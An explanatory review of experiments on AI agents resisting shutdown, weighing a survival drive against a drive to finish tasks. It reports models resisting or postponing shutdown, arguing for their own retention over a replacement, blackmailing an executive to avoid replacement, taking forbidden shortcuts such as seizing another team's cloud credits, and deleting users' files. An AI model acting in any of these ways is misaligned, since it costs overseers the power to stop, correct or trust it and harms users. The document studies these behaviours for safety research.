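Gemini's written reasoning suggests why it sometimes failed to comply. In every failure after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 33% of the failures under the original instructions, and 89% of the much smaller number after the warning, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

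The clear statement also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs, whether or not they were told about the replacement. The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this experiment was too sensitive to wording to detect one.

BlueDot, which organises projects for people learning about AI safety, published an independent replication. A participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini and found that it resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. With instructions adapted from DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. That doesn't rule out a low rate of resistance, since a model that resisted 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

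Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that Palisade had never claimed to have found an overall survival motive, and that it agrees with Nanda that the resistance comes substantially from something like a task-completion drive.

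The same researcher pointed out that, with enough searching, somebody can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces almost any behaviour, so what such results can prove depends on how long the search took. Palisade found the resistance on roughly its second attempt.

### Separating the two drives

To tell the drives apart, researchers would have to vary independently whether an obstacle blocks the task and whether it threatens the agent's continued operation. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented rates at which different agents would remove the obstacle.

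| Obstacle | Example | Task-completion drive only | Survival drive only | Both drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the task, no threat | Another program has locked the database that the agent needs | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Blocks the task and threatens the agent | A timer will end the session halfway through the task | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Threatens the agent, doesn't block the task | The timer will end the session after the agent has delivered its work | 0% | 50% | 50% |
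| Neither | A timer will delete old logs that nobody needs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the drives act independently. An agent with both drives leaves the halfway timer alone only if neither makes it act, so it interferes in 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60% of runs.

A shutdown timer that goes off after the work is done is the best test for a weak survival drive. If an agent removes neutral obstacles in 20% of runs and mid-task shutdowns in 22%, and the two drives act independently, its survival drive alone would make it act in only 2.5% of runs, since 1 − (0.8 × 0.975) = 0.22. Detecting such a small difference mid-task takes thousands of runs. After the task is finished, an agent with only a task-completion drive has no reason to touch the timer, and 120 runs give a 95% chance of seeing an agent with both drives interfere at least once.

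DeepMind's runs with the shutdown at the end come close to this test, and o3, o4-mini and Gemini complied every time. But by then the instruction to shut down was the only one left. Shutting down had become the task, so a drive to complete tasks would have worked against any weak survival drive. A better test would mention the coming shutdown in a file that the agent reads anyway, without asking the agent to act on it.

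A shutdown and a locked database also differ in ways that can bias the comparison. A shutdown often comes as an order from a person, while a locked database just returns an error. If agents obey orders more readily than they accept errors, the locked database gives too high a baseline and could hide a survival drive. But a shutdown ends every chance of finishing the task, while an agent can often get around a lock. That makes the baseline too low, so an agent that cares only about its task might appear to have a survival drive. A much fairer comparison would be an order to stop using the database for the rest of the session, enforced by a control that the agent could disable.

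### Tests with neutral obstacles

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a set of tests in which something outside a coding agent's control blocks a solvable task. In one, the agent has to repair code in a folder that only the machine's administrator can change. The researchers mark the step when the agent has seen enough to know it needs outside help, then record how long it keeps going and what it tries. Nothing threatens the agent, so a baseline should count unauthorised attempts after that step.

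*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison. It tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a team was running out of cloud credits. The agent could reduce usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

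The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Calling success critical, or describing the stakes as existential, made almost no difference. In a separate comparison where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it much less often when it didn't help with the task. An audit of the shortcuts, done mostly by other models, found that the agent had usually tried the approved procedure first.

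These results are good evidence that blocking a task makes agents break rules, even though the blocked runs also changed how easily the agent could get around the controls. They are weaker evidence about the effect of threats. In one of the seven tasks, the virtual machine the agent is working on is about to be switched off. In another, a cost-saving system is about to end a training run. Only the first shutdown affects the agent's own machine. That task was among the three with the most shortcuts, and the training-run task was not.

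Agents took many shortcuts on the machine facing shutdown, but they also took many in two tasks that don't threaten them, one involving cloud credits and the other a software update interrupted by maintenance. The shutdown result is therefore not clear evidence of a survival drive. The tasks also differ in how tempting their shortcuts are, and in the shutdown task, forging a submission counted as a shortcut even if the agent didn't interfere with the shutdown. To separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the deadline, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues would need a version of the task with the same deadline but no shutdown.

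### Tests that threaten the agent

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. A model failed if it refused, asked for a delay or kept working. Failure rates were 0.8% on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time in each.

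Some of these failures have little to do with either drive. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0% of the Terminal-Bench cases in earlier runs without digital signatures, but in none when it could check a signature to see whether the request was genuine. It may have been right to be suspicious, because anybody can write "stop" in a file. When the researchers planted false stop requests in the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. Counting every refusal as resistance would therefore make the more easily fooled model look safer.

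Other failures look like the result of a drive to complete the task. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Models failed least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits a task-completion drive, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But that message also didn't tell the agent to terminate, so it removed much of the threat along with the task.

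Biyani and colleagues didn't include neutral orders, though their method would make this easy. At the same points in the same sessions, they could insert a signed order to drop the task and wait for a new one. If agents resisted that order as often as a shutdown order, there would be no extra resistance to shutdown to explain.

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, did vary the threat separately. They built 11 situations in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as holding back a message from a chief executive. They changed 12 features independently, including whether the model faced replacement or restriction and whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

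Threats tended to increase misconduct, but less consistently than conflicting goals did. When giving the model a goal or adding a conflict had a large effect, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything also made little difference. An agent trying to survive should have no reason to hide a message if its replacement will go ahead anyway. The researchers caution that they made the misconduct's likely effect less obvious than the threats, so the models may have missed it.

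### Threats with no task in the way

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to the threat of replacement when they have no task to finish. They showed each model the test scores of two AI systems, with the newer one slightly better on average, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. It showed self-preservation bias if it recommended its own system in both roles.

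The rate of such reversals ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A drive to complete tasks doesn't obviously explain this, so it is probably the best evidence against reading all survival-like behaviour as a by-product of tasks. When the same models judged the two systems as outsiders, they generally gave the same verdicts as when they played the replacement, so the bias appeared mainly when they played the system in use.

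However, a model given the role of the current system may think its job is to defend that system. Migliarini and colleagues could test this by having the model speak for a database program that a company wants to replace. If it defended the program just as strongly, the bias wouldn't come from the model favouring itself. The models only gave advice, so the study doesn't show that they would act on this bias. A low score isn't always reassuring either. In a version of the test with real products, Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it, which suggests deference more than good judgement.

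The same problem arises in a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. Most of the models blackmailed an executive to prevent their own replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and their successor would have the same priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models sometimes justified themselves by their value to the company, and that the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve their goals. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet separate self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design. A matched version in which the executive planned to replace a colleague or a piece of software instead of the model would help distinguish the two.

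### Agents that delete themselves

Some agents have destroyed the programs they were running in. *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, a post on the code editor Cursor's forum, describes an agent that was moving a project to a different software framework. It tried and failed to delete some old files, and then, according to the user, deleted everything on the computer, "including itself". If this is accurate, the agent over-recovered, since it was responding to a failed command and could have left the files alone.

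In *Cursor wiped out my entire laptop*, Miguel_Costa reports losing his files and applications during a small programming job. Cursor itself was gone, so he couldn't look up its version number. He didn't know what had happened, so this has to count as an accident. A user of Google's Antigravity editor found that the whole editor crashed when the agent tried to stop programs named "node".

These episodes are weak evidence against a strong survival drive that is always active, because an agent with one should be careful about commands that could end its own session. The evidence is weak partly because the agents may not have realised that their commands would affect the editor, and people can kill themselves by accident without lacking a will to live. The model also runs on its provider's servers, so deleting Cursor from a laptop leaves the model intact. In a controlled test, experimenters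 could tell the agent plainly that a clean-up command would also remove its own program, then compare how often it goes ahead with how often it does so when the command would remove another program that the user needs just as much.

### Can famous deletions serve as a baseline?

The Replit and PocketOS incidents can't provide a baseline rate for explaining away the results of a shutdown experiment, since they became public only because they went badly. They also involved different models, tasks and permissions from most shutdown experiments, so a rate from the incidents couldn't be subtracted from a rate in the experiments.

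The PocketOS incident is a counterexample to the claim that only a survival drive could make an agent ignore its permissions and destroy something important. But these incidents can't show that a given case of shutdown resistance came only from a drive to complete the task. For that, researchers would need to know how often the same model overrides comparable obstacles in the same setting when shutdown isn't at stake.

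Public shutdown experiments also have a selection problem, because researchers often adjust a scenario until something interesting happens. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how this can make a threat to the model seem to cause more misbehaviour than it does. Suppose a model behaves well in a scenario where a company is about to replace it. Researchers keep changing details until it misbehaves, then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. The decline could be mistaken for evidence of a survival drive, because any change to a scenario chosen for its extreme result would tend to lower the rate of misbehaviour. To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their own scenarios on random combinations of features, so that the runs with a threat received no special attention.

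A baseline matters just as much when shutdown resistance falls. If a new model interferes with shutdowns half as often as the old one, its survival drive may have weakened. But if it also removes neutral obstacles half as often, it may just have become less inclined to interfere with anything people set up. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the two explanations predict different behaviour when a threat doesn't look like a shutdown.

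### Do clear instructions remove a survival drive or outweigh it?

A model could want to keep running and still comply because it cares more about following instructions. Let *o* be the weight that the model gives to obeying the shutdown order, *t* the weight it gives to finishing the task, and *s* the weight it gives to its own survival. It complies if

o > t + s

Telling the model that shutdown comes first makes *o* large. If *o* is 10 and *t* is 3, the model complies whether *s* is 0 or 6, so perfect compliance shows only that *s* is less than 7. With ambiguous instructions, *o* and *t* are much closer, so even a small *s* could change the outcome.

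DeepMind's team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, but only after the clear statement had already brought compliance to 100%. This weakens what should have been the most revealing part of the experiment. If the team had added the same news to the weaker advance warning, where Gemini failed to comply in 16% of runs, a higher failure rate would have been evidence of a survival drive, and an unchanged rate would have been much better evidence against one than the actual result.

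*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges the classic argument that agents are likely to resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. It argues that agents usually have several goals, so staying on may help with one and still be the wrong choice once the agent has weighed them all. A coding agent, for example, may have to both finish a task and obey its user. An agent therefore won't necessarily pursue survival just because it is useful, and one that obeys may still give survival some weight.

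Agents facing neutral obstacles also respond to clear instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked versions of their three worst tasks with two Gemini models, which took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to 4 of 18, and so did a more specific rule and an approved way to record that the task was stuck. Whether an agent responds to instructions is therefore a poor way to tell the drives apart, at least when the response is this strong.

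Of the 12 shortcuts that remained across these three variants, nine involved the cloud credits and three the software update. None occurred in the task where the agent's own machine was about to disappear. The sample is small, but the rule-breaking that was hardest to prevent did not involve the agent's survival.

When Migliarini and colleagues told one Qwen model to accept replacement, its rate of self-preserving reversals fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. The rate for a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. The first model still favoured itself in nearly a third of cases despite the instruction, which could mean that some of the bias is robust or that this model follows instructions poorly.

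### Could protecting the task become a habit?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same useful means, such as staying on. Nanda distinguishes between a narrow and a general kind. In the narrow kind, an agent resists shutdown only as long as it sees that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has given the agent a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, although instructions may still override it. Nanda thinks the narrow kind fully explains Palisade's results, though this doesn't show that the general kind is absent.

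A critic of the reanalysis thought that this difference matters less than Nanda suggests. A model with no lasting drive to survive could still conclude in each session that it needs to stay on. If nearly every task led to that conclusion, the model would behave much like one with a survival drive. Nanda replied that the difference affects what people can do about the behaviour. If the goal comes from the prompt, the user can add an instruction that shutdown always takes priority, but that instruction may not work if the model carries a goal from one session to the next.

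Training might also turn a tendency to protect tasks into a general survival drive. Suppose a model practises on 10,000 different tasks and earns nothing when a session ends early. Deleting an old table to clear an error helps with a few of those tasks, but keeping the session alive helps with all of them. If the model can prevent an early end, training will reward doing so far more consistently than it rewards any particular trick for clearing an error. The model may eventually keep its session alive even when it has nothing left to do.

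*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some evidence that self-preservation can spread beyond the examples a model learned it from. The researchers trained models on single answers that gave reasons to keep the model running, such as the loss of unfinished work. The models then produced arguments for their own preservation in longer conversations about shutdowns, replacements and lockouts, which were not in the training data. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave explicit reasons in the first person.

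That experiment taught self-preservation directly, so it shows that the habit can generalise but not that ordinary coding tasks create it. To test this, a developer could repeat the two-by-two comparison at several points during training. A growing drive to complete tasks would make the model interfere more often with anything that blocks the task. If a separate habit of self-preservation were forming, the model would also start to interfere with shutdowns that arrive after its work is done.

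### An agent doesn't need self-interest to be dangerous

Crane's customers temporarily lost their bookings, though no survival drive was involved. An agent that disables a safety control to finish a report makes the control just as useless as one that disables it to preserve itself. Subtracting the baseline helps explain a shutdown result, but it doesn't make the agent easier to stop. In the example with rates of 20% and 22%, operators should worry about the full 22%, not just the two-point difference.

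A high baseline could be the more urgent problem, because agents meet ordinary obstacles far more often than shutdowns. It also means a coding agent may resist being stopped at the worst time, when it is in the middle of a harmful task and pursuing completion most strongly.

The right remedy depends on why an agent resists being stopped. If it resists because of its task, an operator can cancel the task, give the agent an acceptable way to report failure, or tell it that stopping takes priority. These measures should be less effective against an agent that values its own continuation whatever its task. Such an agent might also act before anyone orders a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would pass their test perfectly. A drive to complete the task could also motivate that manipulation, but only while the agent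 still had something to finish.
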